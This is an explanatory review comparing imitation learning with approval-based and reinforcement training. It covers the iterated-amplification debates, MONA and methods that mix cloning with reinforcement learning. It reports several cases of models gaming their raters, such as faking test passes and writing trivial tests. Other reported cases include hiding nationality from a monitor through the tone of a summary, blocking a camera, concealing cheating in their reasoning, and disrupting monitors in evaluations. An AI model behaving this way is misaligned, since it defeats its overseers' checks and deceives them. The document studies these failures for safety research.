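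This works only if the ratings are sound in the new situations. If a rater judges the car only on its forward speed, driving along the verge scores as well as returning to the road. A reward model that has learned from comparisons of ordinary answers may be just as unreliable when it rates an answer that starts by claiming there are 60 million Danes. DAgger's expert similarly has to know what to do in situations they would normally avoid, but a rater can approve a good recovery without being able to produce one.

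The model also has to make mistakes to learn from them. This matters little when it writes text, but more when it controls a robot. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that real attempts take time, equipment and often human effort, and that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. This is one reason cloning remains attractive in robotics, even though it doesn't let the robot learn from its own errors. According to Park and Levine, large-scale robot control still relies mainly on cloning and other forms of imitation.

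Park and Levine's experiments also give a reason to be careful about blaming every failure of cloning on drift. In some tasks, clones kept improving after they had begun to overfit, and in one task they did slightly better with 10,000 demonstrations than with 50,000. One possible explanation is that an overfitted clone follows the nearest demonstration more closely and so stays in familiar situations, but they had only indirect evidence for this.

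### Generalisation and forgetting in language models

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) argues that RL on a model's own answers makes it forget less of what it could do before than SFT does. Comparisons of the two kinds of training usually change both the source of the answers and how the objective weights them at once.

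A small calculation can separate these effects. Suppose a question has three correct answers, and a model gives A 15% of the time, B 4.9% and C 0.1%, so it is correct 20% of the time. The demonstrator always gives C. The table shows how far different kinds of training move the model on this question if they continue until it is always correct. The figures are KL divergences from the starting model, averaged over the trained model's answers.

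| Training | Final answers | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrator | Always C | 6.9 nats |
| Cloning the model's own correct answers | 75% A, 24.5% B, 0.5% C | 1.6 nats |
| Policy gradient on the model's own answers | Mostly A | 1.6 to 1.9 nats |

Of all the policies that are always correct, cloning the model's own correct answers produces the one closest to the original model. The change is therefore small because the answers are the model's own, and reinforcement learning isn't required. If the training data contained only the demonstrator's answers, rewarding them would still move the model towards C.

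A smaller change on one question may disturb the model's other skills less, because they depend on the same parameters. The calculation can't show this, because it doesn't measure behaviour on other tasks. The advantage also depends on the model already having a reasonable chance of success. If it gave a correct answer once in a million tries, even the smallest possible change would be 13.8 nats, and training would rarely find a correct answer to learn from.

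Earlier experiments suggest that both the objective and the source of the data affect performance on new questions. Wu and colleagues improved test accuracy in mathematics by changing only the weights on words in the same demonstrations, so the gain had to come from the objective.

The experiments on Reddit summaries that Swamy discusses got better results by training on new pairs of the model's own summaries, with the same objective. But a reward model had selected those pairs, so the gain didn't come only from using the model's own text.

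Cloning doesn't always lead to memorisation either. For instance, Yue and colleagues tested a model that had copied a stronger model's solutions, and it solved more test problems than the model it started from.

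## Models that learn to exploit the rater

A model that trains on its own answers can learn to recover from mistakes that nobody demonstrated, but it can also find answers that the overseer rates too highly. The pineapple model might cite a nonexistent customs report for a wrong figure. If the overseer likes cited sources and never looks them up, this answer scores better than an honest estimate. Learning to write such answers is an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high rating in a way the designers did not intend.

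### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai raised this problem when he asked why Christiano and Ought had moved from imitation to approval in iterated amplification. His argument has four steps:

1. The overseer has a flaw, so some bad answer gets a higher rating than the good ones.
2. If training goes on for long enough, the model samples an answer of this kind.
3. The update makes that answer more probable, because its rating is high.
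4. After enough updates, the model gives it most of the time.

A model can learn to exploit a flaw in its overseer only if the flaw affects all the ratings, because random mistakes would average out with more ratings. Never looking up sources is one such flaw.

The rarer an exploit is, the longer a model usually takes to sample it. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting a flaw in each answer, a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million rated answers, has a 99.5% chance of including at least one exploit. If the chance per answer is one in a billion, this falls to 0.5%. Better exploration makes rare exploits easier to find, as well as rare good answers.

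A small error in the ratings can also produce a large update. Suppose GRPO compares 32 answers, of which 31 are honest and score 0.8, while one exploits a flaw in the rater and scores 1. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the exploit gets a weight of 5.6, the same as the only success on a hard problem where the other 31 answers score 0.

Leike and colleagues acknowledged that reward hacking might be the greatest weakness of their approach, but they noted that learned rewards had worked in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated movement. Dai suspected that they worked there because limited computation left the models too little time to find flaws in the rewards, and he didn't expect these successes to last as training grew.

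Saunders agreed with the objection and suggested two possible solutions, though nobody had worked out either. The overseer could examine each new answer more thoroughly as training went on. If every answer had a 0.1% chance of fooling the overseer, 10,000 answers would almost certainly include at least one that did. If the chance instead fell with the square of the number of answers so far (0.1% for the first, 0.025% for the second), the total risk would stay below 0.17% however long training lasted. This solution assumes that enough effort always exposes a bad answer. Alternatively, the overseer could reject anything doubtful and accept the loss of many good answers.

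### Christiano's replies

Christiano suggested two partial remedies, both of which he thought were tricky but might help. One is to keep the model, during training, close to a policy that tries to imitate the overseer. The other is "meeting halfway", in which the demonstrator adapts to the learner.

His main reply was that designers have to fix the overseer's flaws anyway. To be competitive, a deployed system has to search many possible actions for the one with the highest estimated rating, and that search can find a flaw just as training can. Iterated amplification also amplifies any search the human overseers do.

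Dai answered that a search by the overseer is likely to be safer than a search by the training algorithm. The overseer knows the particular question and can decide how many candidates to consider and which kinds might trigger a flaw and should be avoided. A training algorithm applies the same precautions to every question, and its designers have to choose them in advance.

A simple calculation partly supports Dai. If one answer in a million is an exploit, an overseer who compares ten candidates per question has a 1-in-100,000 chance of encountering one each time. Over a million questions, the overseer will encounter about ten. But each search starts afresh, whereas a policy gradient makes an exploit more likely every time the exploit succeeds. Iterated amplification removes some of this advantage, because the next model learns from the answers the overseer selected.

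To fix the flaws themselves, Christiano mostly relied on *security amplification*, which arranges many copies of an overseer so that the group is harder to fool than any one copy. Each copy might see only a small piece of a question, which leaves little room for a manipulative argument. Dai had already taken this into account. He compared splitting up tasks to programming, where the instructions can contain their own mistakes. Christiano had also written that the method removes only the flaws that come from the human, not those from the learning process.

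### Humans consulting humans

Hubinger argues for imitation by comparing where each kind of training would end up with unlimited data, computing power and model size. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) explains that in imitative amplification, each new model learns to copy a human who can consult the current model. If the copying is perfect, the final model behaves like a human who consults other humans, who consult further humans, and so on. Christiano called this tree *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In the pineapple example, the person asked about consumption could ask other people about households and restaurants.

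Hubinger called an objective *outer aligned at optimum* if every model that performs perfectly on it is at least trying to do what we want, even if it makes honest mistakes. He thought there was a strong case that imitative amplification meets this standard, because HCH contains only humans, whom the designers can choose and instruct. Real training never reaches the optimum, but he still considered the standard useful. If the optimum is safe, maximizing the objective can't end in disaster, although training can still go wrong before that point.

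Training by approval leads to a different tree, in which humans alternate with models. Each model maximises the approval of a human who consults an earlier model. To show that this tree is safe, designers would have to know how each model wins approval, and Hubinger thought some might well do it by exploiting the rater.

Suppose each person consults three others over three levels, so that 39 assistants contribute to an answer. If 1% of subquestions have an answer that would fool the person who asked, a perfect approval-maximiser always gives that answer. About 32% of the final answers then depend on at least one deceptive answer. The humans in HCH also make mistakes, but training doesn't select those mistakes for being convincing.

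HCH has its own problems. One commenter pointed out that human society also consists only of humans, yet it often does things that no intelligent person would decide to do. Another objected that it's easy to make the tree safe by making it useless, for example by telling everyone to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger accepted this and restated his claim as a prediction that a tree of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than misaligned. It might fail, for example, on problems that need a flash of insight and can't be split into parts.

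Saunders thought this weakness could bring back the original problem. He agreed that imitation is more likely to be safe when people can solve a task by splitting it up, without a search. But he expected many tasks to need a search for the answer with the highest approval. One example was finding better ways to split up problems than people already use. If the humans in the tree run such searches, they can find flaws in their own judgement. If their instructions forbid these searches, the designers again face the unsolved problem of defining a safe limited search.

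He added that designers can restrict approval too. For example, a program could discard every answer outside a class known to be safe, such as direct quotations from a text written by people. When both methods have restrictions like these, imitation and approval differ less than their ideal end points do.

Hubinger also considered a way to get HCH from ratings. The human would write an answer first, then see the model's answer and rate how close the two were. He doubted this would work, because reading the model's answer could change what the human considered close. He acknowledged that training by approval might produce useful ideas that no human would have thought of. It might also produce convincing but worthless ones, and if these took years to fail, approval would look like the better method in the meantime.

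### Whether an imitator can do what its demonstrator would not

The block-stacking robot shows that a poor imitator may do constantly what its demonstrator does only by accident. Cohen and Hutter argue only that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and allowed extinction would be easy to tell apart from a human, whereas its training aims to make it hard to tell apart.

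The table summarises the six counterarguments that Cohen and Hutter considered.

| How an imitator might become dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|
| Good prediction requires choices about what to think about, and the part of the model that makes them might seize resources in order to predict better | This part has only ever affected a computation that ends with the prediction, so it has no reason to believe that it can affect the outside world |
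| The model might suspect that intelligent beings generate its data and plan to insert harmful errors, and so predict those errors | A simpler hypothesis explains the same data without the beings |
| "Achieve this goal perfectly" may be easier to learn than "achieve it as a human would" | Even very thorough human work is easy to distinguish from taking over the world |
| The model might continue a story about an AI that takes over | A human author can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that would really succeed |
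| To simulate human planning, the model needs a planner, which might seek control over people | Computing a plan doesn't carry it out |
| A part of the model with its own goal might imitate well during training and pursue that goal later | Training would gradually remove a part that does nothing except approve the imitation |

The last argument, from Hubinger et al., describes *deceptive alignment*. Cohen and Hutter think the only useful thing the hidden part can do during training is let the imitation through. A fixed signal could do the same, so training should replace the hidden part with something more useful. They admit that this isn't conclusive, since the hidden part may share parameters with the part that imitates. Christiano made the argument about intelligent beings, and he considers it only possibly correct.

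Cohen and Hutter assume that the imitator is accurate. If its KL divergence from the demonstrator, averaged over the demonstrator's behaviour, is D nats, the total probability that it does something the demonstrator never does is at most 1 − e^(−D). The two models in the earlier comparison of coverage had a divergence of about 0.35 nats, which gives a limit of about 30%. A divergence of one millionth of a nat lowers the limit to one in a million, but a model that answers a million questions a day could still do something its demonstrator never would about once a day. The bound also applies only to situations like those in training.

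Scattered errors are unlikely to add up to a plan for taking over the world, so this calculation doesn't refute Cohen and Hutter. But it shows that their argument offers little protection against smaller disasters, such as a fatal drug dose, because the loss measures how often the imitator departs from the demonstrator, not how much harm each departure does. Their argument also seems weaker for an imitator of an amplified overseer, because the behaviour of individual humans is a poorer guide to what thousands of assistants would do together.

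### Approving steps for their foreseen results

Cohen and Hutter saw the main danger in agents that plan over the long term, including those trained by reinforcement learning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) keeps reinforcement learning but shortens the planning horizon. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the model earns a reward that includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Training ignores the rewards from later steps, so the model can benefit from planning ahead only when the overseer sees the point of the plan.

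In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. An evaluator checked whether each test was correct, but ignored whether the tests covered the whole task. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, but the code then earns 0.5 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones:

| Tests | Total reward for writing them, ordinary reinforcement learning | Reward for writing them, MONA |
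|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests, while MONA gives the model no reason to prefer trivial or thorough ones. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times with each method, using the same ratings. They told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write trivial tests. That model earned more reward than the one trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

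In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. It scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, and the monitor almost never penalised it. MONA scored roughly as well as possible without that information. Each method had five runs.

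The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded nationality secretly. They thought the original model was probably already reluctant to mention it.

The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in two. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the approval was noisy, agents needed to plan further ahead to do the task well, but they could still perform well without hacking at some planning lengths.

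The protection failed when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers also rated each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking the copy's decision. The model being trained learned to influence this copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected decisions again. An overseer using MONA therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing how it turns out.

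Dai's objection still applies to MONA, because a single overrated answer is enough for his argument. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their programming model could cheat in one step by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs. A model can also flatter a user or persuade an overseer that a bad step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues argued that designers can detect and prevent single-step cheating more easily than a hack spread over several steps, provided the steps are short enough to judge.

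Farquhar and colleagues also proved that MONA can improve on imitation. If the approval equals the reward that an expert would earn after each step, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert. The overseer's foresight limits MONA, so it probably wouldn't have found AlphaGo's Move 37. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose failures they considered easier to detect and less dangerous.

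In 2026, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes revisited Christiano's approval-directed agents. He rejects iterated amplification because he doesn't expect it to produce very powerful AI, but he thinks the original idea may be worth saving. An agent that maximises a future rating has a reason to deceive the rater. An approval-directed agent judges a plan by what its overseer would think of it now, so a plan to brainwash the overseer scores badly, even if the overseer would approve of everything afterwards.

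Byrnes thinks human pride can work this way. A person who admires an honest friend would like the friend's praise, but may refuse to earn it with a lie because they imagine what the friend would think of lying. He takes this as evidence that general intelligence can coexist with this kind of motivation, though he offers no plan for building it into AI. A human can't judge every plan an agent considers, so the agent needs a learned substitute for its overseer. This substitute may be wrong or may not handle ideas beyond the overseer's knowledge. A commenter added that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts from what is actually good.

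### Reward hacking in current models

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to behave badly in unrelated tests. Outsiders couldn't check this on Anthropic's own models, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. One let a program exit before the tests ran, and another let it change the test report to "passed".

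In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat in most runs. In another version, the instructions didn't mention the loopholes, but the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described them. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models then misbehaved in three of the tests, and their overall scores.

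| Model and run | Overall score | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Most of the increase came from one test. Golechha and colleagues compared these models with others that had the same training but no working loopholes. The increase was clear for Olmo 32B. It was less certain for Olmo 7B because its comparison model had also become slightly worse. The invented documents alone had already raised Olmo 32B's score. Cheating therefore seems able to cause wider misbehaviour in open models, but doesn't do so consistently.

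The experiment also bears on Christiano's suggestion of keeping the model close to its starting policy. The researchers tried three settings of the KL penalty, including zero, and most models cheated at most settings. With the strongest penalty, one model cheated but wrote in its reasoning that it was solving the problem properly. It misbehaved less in the other tests, but its cheating would have been harder to notice. A stronger penalty might prevent cheating, but it would also limit what the model could learn.

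*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose when models began to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. Training prompts that presented cheating as acceptable nearly eliminated the increase, although the models still cheated. The wider misbehaviour may depend partly on what a model learns about what its cheating means. Training a model beforehand on documents that described cheating as acceptable changed its stated beliefs but didn't give the same protection.

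Models outside such experiments also exploit their scorers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The test used over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

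METR wanted to estimate the length of task that GPT-5.6 completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports an estimate of about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice. Other ways of treating the cheating gave different estimates, the highest over 270 hours, and METR considered none of them reliable. Greenblatt (2026) investigated a separate incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found that OpenAI agents had worked for days to make a scorer accept their cheats. Both investigations examined models' behavior, so they can't establish which part of training caused it.

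### Selecting answers without reinforcement learning

A developer can stop using policy gradients and still train a model to exploit its rater. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the rater and gets the highest rating. The developer samples 16 answers to each question, keeps the highest-rated one and trains a new model to imitate the kept answers. The table shows what happens if the developer repeats this and each new model imitates perfectly.

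| Rounds of selection and cloning | Share of answers that exploit the flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 98% |

Every update in this example is behavioural cloning, but three rounds of choosing from 16 answers select exploits as strongly as one choice from 4,096. Planning can search more widely without changing the model. A planner that considers ten options at each of six steps compares a million plans. If each plan independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting the rating model, the planner has a 63% chance of finding at least one exploit.

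For this reason, one participant in a later debate doubted that banning reinforcement learning would be an effective safety rule. They thought that rewarding actions by an overseer's judgement, not their actual consequences, was about as risky as imitation and possibly more competitive. They preferred training smaller models this way to building larger imitators. Another thought that switching the objective from imitation to approval was more likely to cause problems than making the imitators larger, but didn't think problems were particularly likely in either case.

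If nobody used ratings to select the demonstrations, cloning them avoids this pressure during training. But if a developer then samples 1,000 answers from the clone and shows the user only the highest-rated one, an exploit with a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing in each answer will reach the user 63% of the time.

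## Ways of combining the two objectives

Saunders thought designers could use both objectives within iterated amplification. They could train the model to imitate demonstrations where these were good, and train it on ratings where the demonstrations were poor or the model couldn't reproduce them. They could also choose the objective separately for each kind of question the system answers.

His example was a system that plays an Atari game:

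| Question | How the model learns to answer it |
|---|---|
| What is a good action in this position? | The overseer rates the action |
| How good is this action? | The model imitates an assisted overseer, who asks the next question first |
| What is the most useful thing to know about the action's consequences? | The overseer rates how useful the information is |

Training only the first answer on ratings would make the system better at choosing actions but not at judging them. Training the third answer on ratings as well gives the judge better information, which improves the ratings of the first answer. Saunders thought a system trained this way could learn to split up problems better than the demonstrators did. He also warned that many such updates might take the system far from anything the demonstrators did, so designers might need to limit how far it could move.

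Developers have since found several ways to combine demonstrations and ratings within the training of a single model.

### Cloning first

The simplest combination is to train a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then continue training it with a policy gradient, as developers of language models usually do. If the imitating policy succeeds even occasionally, reinforcement learning can reinforce those successes. But the policy that best matches the demonstrations isn't always the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

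Take the overseer who estimates pineapples from consumption 60% of the time, uses import statistics 30% of the time and otherwise writes that nobody knows. If this overseer gives only four demonstrations, there is a 24% chance that none of them uses import statistics, the method the overseer rates highest. Suppose three use consumption and one says that nobody knows. A perfect clone of these demonstrations uses consumption 75% of the time and says that nobody knows 25% of the time. It never uses import statistics, so a policy gradient can never reinforce that method.

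Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, proposed a clone that allows for what the demonstrations may have missed. Suppose a situation offers A possible actions, and the demonstrator took action a in n(a) out of n demonstrations. An ordinary clone takes that action with probability n(a)/n. Their version starts from the assumption that the demonstrator could equally well have any set of habits, and updates this assumption on the demonstrations. The result is

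p(a) = (n(a) + 1) / (n + A)

The formula adds variety only where demonstrations are scarce. With four demonstrations and three possible answers, import statistics now have a probability of 1/7, or 14%. With 400 demonstrations in the expected proportions, the three probabilities are 59.8%, 30.0% and 10.2%, almost the same as the overseer's.

Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere would also fill the gaps, but it would worsen the clone's behaviour in situations it knew well. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that such a policy must use less randomness as the dataset grows if it is to perform as well as an ordinary clone in the worst case. It may then need very many samples to find an action the demonstrator would take. Mixing a little of their version into the clone avoids this. With 10 possible actions and 20 steps, the mixture needs roughly 30 times as many samples as the demonstrator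 to produce one of the demonstrator's rarer actions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. They also proved that no method that performs as well as the clone can do this with far fewer samples.

A program can't count a robot's movements this way, because they vary continuously. Instead, the researchers used ordinary supervised learning to train a group of predictors, each on a different random resampling of the demonstrations. Where the predictors disagree, the demonstrations leave the right movement uncertain, so the program adds more noise to the demonstrated movement before cloning it, also by supervised learning.

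They then let each clone attempt a task up to 2,000 times and trained a value function on the outcomes. At each moment, they sampled several movements from the clone and used the one the value function rated highest. The table shows average success on 16 simulated kitchen tasks.

| Clone | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Same noise everywhere | 20.9% | 47.6% |
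| More noise where predictors disagree | 23.5% | 63.4% |

The three clones performed about equally well before reinforcement learning, so a developer comparing them then would have had little reason to prefer the last one. On a real robot arm, with ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot and 100 practice attempts, the ordinary clone improved from 3 successes in 20 to 5, and the modified clone improved from 7 to 13. In one simulated task with a policy gradient, the modified clone needed about half as many attempts to reach 75% success.

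The extra variety helped mainly by giving the value function better movements to choose from. When Wagenmaker and colleagues collected practice data with the ordinary clone but selected among the modified clone's movements, success on a lifting task was 82.7%. The reverse combination reached 29.4%. This test used selection, so it doesn't explain the gains from a policy gradient. They left open whether their method would help language models.

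### Staying close to the clone

With a KL penalty, the model stays closer to the clone during reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p₀(x) )

where p₀ is the clone and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the program subtracts β log(p(x)/p₀(x)) from the rating of each sampled answer, which requires only the two models' probabilities for that answer.

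The best policy under this objective has a simple formula. Let Z be the sum of p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all answers, and define

p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the rating in the objective makes p₀ cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p*(x) )

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of the model from p*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The best policy is therefore p*, which multiplies each answer's probability under the clone by exp(r(x)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

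Suppose one answer has a rating of 1 and all the others 0. The table shows how often the best policy gives that answer.

| Probability under the clone | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 94% | Almost always | Almost always |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 13% | 96% | Almost always |
| 0.000001 | Almost never | 0.01% | 2% | 99.8% |

For a correct answer with an initial probability of 0.001, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 turns a policy that usually fails into one that nearly always succeeds. The policy succeeds half the time at β = 0.145 for this answer, and at β = 0.072 for one with an initial probability of one in a million. The same β can therefore constrain the policy too much on one question and have little effect on another.

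The size of the rating advantage matters too, which gives some protection against reward hacking. Suppose ordinary answers score 0.8, and an exploit that starts at a probability of 0.001 scores 1. With β = 0.1, the best policy uses the exploit only 0.7% of the time, because its advantage is 0.2. But if ordinary answers score 0, the policy uses the exploit 96% of the time. An excellent answer with the same starting probability and rating would become equally common, because the penalty depends on how unusual an answer is for the clone, not on whether it is good.

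The formula describes only the end of training, and the penalty doesn't help the model find a good answer that it almost never samples.

A penalty can also preserve skills that the reward doesn't test. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) cites earlier experiments with a model that learned to act from online videos. Without the penalty, training collapsed after some initial progress, apparently because the model forgot skills before reinforcement learning could use them. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers increasingly leave the penalty out in mathematics, where a program checks the answers, and its own experiments leave it out too.

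### Adding a cloning loss

A program can keep using the demonstrations during reinforcement learning by adding the two objectives together. Saunders pointed to an early example, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, which Hester and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017. The algorithm trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action in an Atari game. On demonstrated moves, an extra loss pushes the estimate for the demonstrator's action above all the others by a fixed margin. The network first learns from the demonstrations alone, then starts to play and learns from a mix of the demonstrations and records of its own games.

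With a policy gradient, the sum to maximise for one question is

Σ p(x) r(x) + λ Σ o(x) log p(x)

where o(x) is how often the overseer gives answer x and λ is the weight on cloning. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best probability for each answer is λ o(x) / (μ − r(x)), with μ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. For the overseer who splits answers 60/30/10 and rates them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3, a weight of 0.1 gives 39.7% consumption, 58.5% import statistics and 1.8% "nobody knows".

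The model keeps giving the worst answer occasionally as long as the cloning loss is in place, because the overseer demonstrated that answer. Lowering the loss's weight to zero during training removes the pressure to copy it but keeps the benefit of cloning early on.

Poyarkov and colleagues did this with OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. They kept the extra loss at full weight for 100,000 steps of simulated practice, reduced it steadily over the next 200,000 and then removed it. The loss used the original demonstrations in one version, and in another it pulled the model towards the action probabilities of a frozen clone. The table compares success rates in familiar scenes and in scenes that differ in appearance, wording or the movements required.

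| Training | Practice steps | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 0 | 82% | 62% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 64% |
| PPO started from the clone | 1 million | 87% | 69% |
| PPO plus cloning of demonstrations | 1 million | 91% | 74% |
| PPO plus guidance from the frozen clone | 1 million | 93% | 77% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 77% |

Training guided by the frozen clone matched PPO without the clone, using half the practice. Starting PPO from the clone worked less well, particularly in scenes that required different movements, where it succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 67% for PPO without the clone. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that a model that has closely fitted the demonstrations may be harder to change afterwards.

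They think guidance from the clone worked better than the demonstrations partly because a full set of probabilities contains more information than a single demonstrated action. It may also have helped that the clone provided guidance in the situations the learner reached, as DAgger's expert does, while the demonstrations covered only situations the demonstrator reached.

This guidance averages over the frozen clone's actions, so it uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the penalty derived above, which can change the best policy a lot. For the answer with a starting probability of 0.001 and a weight of 0.2, the best policy gives that answer 80% of the time instead of 13%. The other answers keep 20% because the reverse penalty mainly penalizes abandoning what the clone often does, while the usual one penalizes favouring what it rarely does.

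The weight needs tuning. An initial weight of 0.6 gave the results in the table, but a weight of 0.1 gave 68% and 52%, worse than PPO with no guidance. It is unclear why a small weight would do worse than no guidance when a larger one helps. Most configurations had only two training runs and some had one, so chance may explain part of this.

Adding a cloning loss has sometimes lowered the performance of language models. When Yan and colleagues added one to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the average score fell from 45.5% to 40.1%. They thought the model was copying the demonstrations too rigidly, including their great length.

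#### When the gradients disagree

Such failures may occur because the two gradients point in partly opposite directions and cancel. Poyarkov and colleagues checked for this in their robot model and saw no noticeable conflict. By contrast, *Decouple before Integration* (2026) measured a conflict ratio close to 0.5 throughout joint training with cloning and GRPO. In *CORD*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found opposing gradients in 48.2% of the updates in one training log for a shopping agent, where a teacher model replaced the demonstrations.

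Two unrelated gradients in a model with millions of parameters also have a negative inner product about half the time, though it is usually close to zero, so a ratio of about half is not alarming by itself. The size of the opposing part matters more than how often it appears.

Several researchers remove the opposing part with a projection. Suppose a is the gradient to protect and b is the other one. If their inner product is negative, the program replaces b with

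b − (a·b / a·a) a

and then adds the result to a. For example, if a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.5, 1), simple addition gives (0.5, 1), which halves the progress in the protected direction. The projection changes b to (0, 1), so the sum is (1, 1). *CGL* (2026) uses this rule to protect the GRPO gradient from the cloning gradient in models that operate graphical interfaces.

The projection also changes which policy training leads to. At the best policy for a weighted sum, the two weighted gradients add to zero, so they point in opposite directions. In the pineapple example, the cloning gradient there pushes the model towards consumption, and the approval gradient pushes it equally hard towards import statistics. A projection that protects approval would remove the cloning gradient completely, and the model would end up using import statistics every time. This suits a designer who wants the demonstrations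 only for early help, but not one who wants them to limit the effect of training on approval.

### Demonstrations and partial solutions on hard problems

A fixed cloning weight is the same for every question, although a demonstration helps most on questions the model can't yet answer. Yan and colleagues' method, LUFFY, adjusts the weight automatically. For each mathematics problem, it samples seven answers from the model and adds one correct solution written by DeepSeek-R1. It then weights each of the eight by its reward minus the average reward of all eight.

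If all seven of the model's answers fail, the average is 1/8, so the demonstration gets a weight of 0.875. If four succeed, its weight is 0.375, and if all seven succeed, it is 0. The demonstration's weight is the share of the group that failed, so imitation fades out as the model learns to solve the problem.

In its basic form, the method has the same weakness as an approval gradient. The update for a demonstrated word is multiplied by p, the probability the model gives that word, so the model learns very little from improbable words. Wu and colleagues had found that this factor helped in cloning. But when Yan and colleagues used it in reinforcement learning, training reinforced the steps that were already probable and had little effect on unfamiliar ones. The model improved quickly at first but ended up no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

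Their remedy replaces p in the objective with p/(p + 0.1), which changes the weight on the cloning gradient for each word as follows, before multiplication by the weight from the group:

| Probability of the demonstrated word | Cloning | Basic mixture | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0098 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

An improbable word now has about ten times as much influence as in the basic mixture, but only a hundredth of the influence it has in cloning.

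The comparison used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 45,000 problems. The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks and on three benchmarks in other subjects.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Cloning | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning plus a cloning loss | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 44.8% |
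| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |

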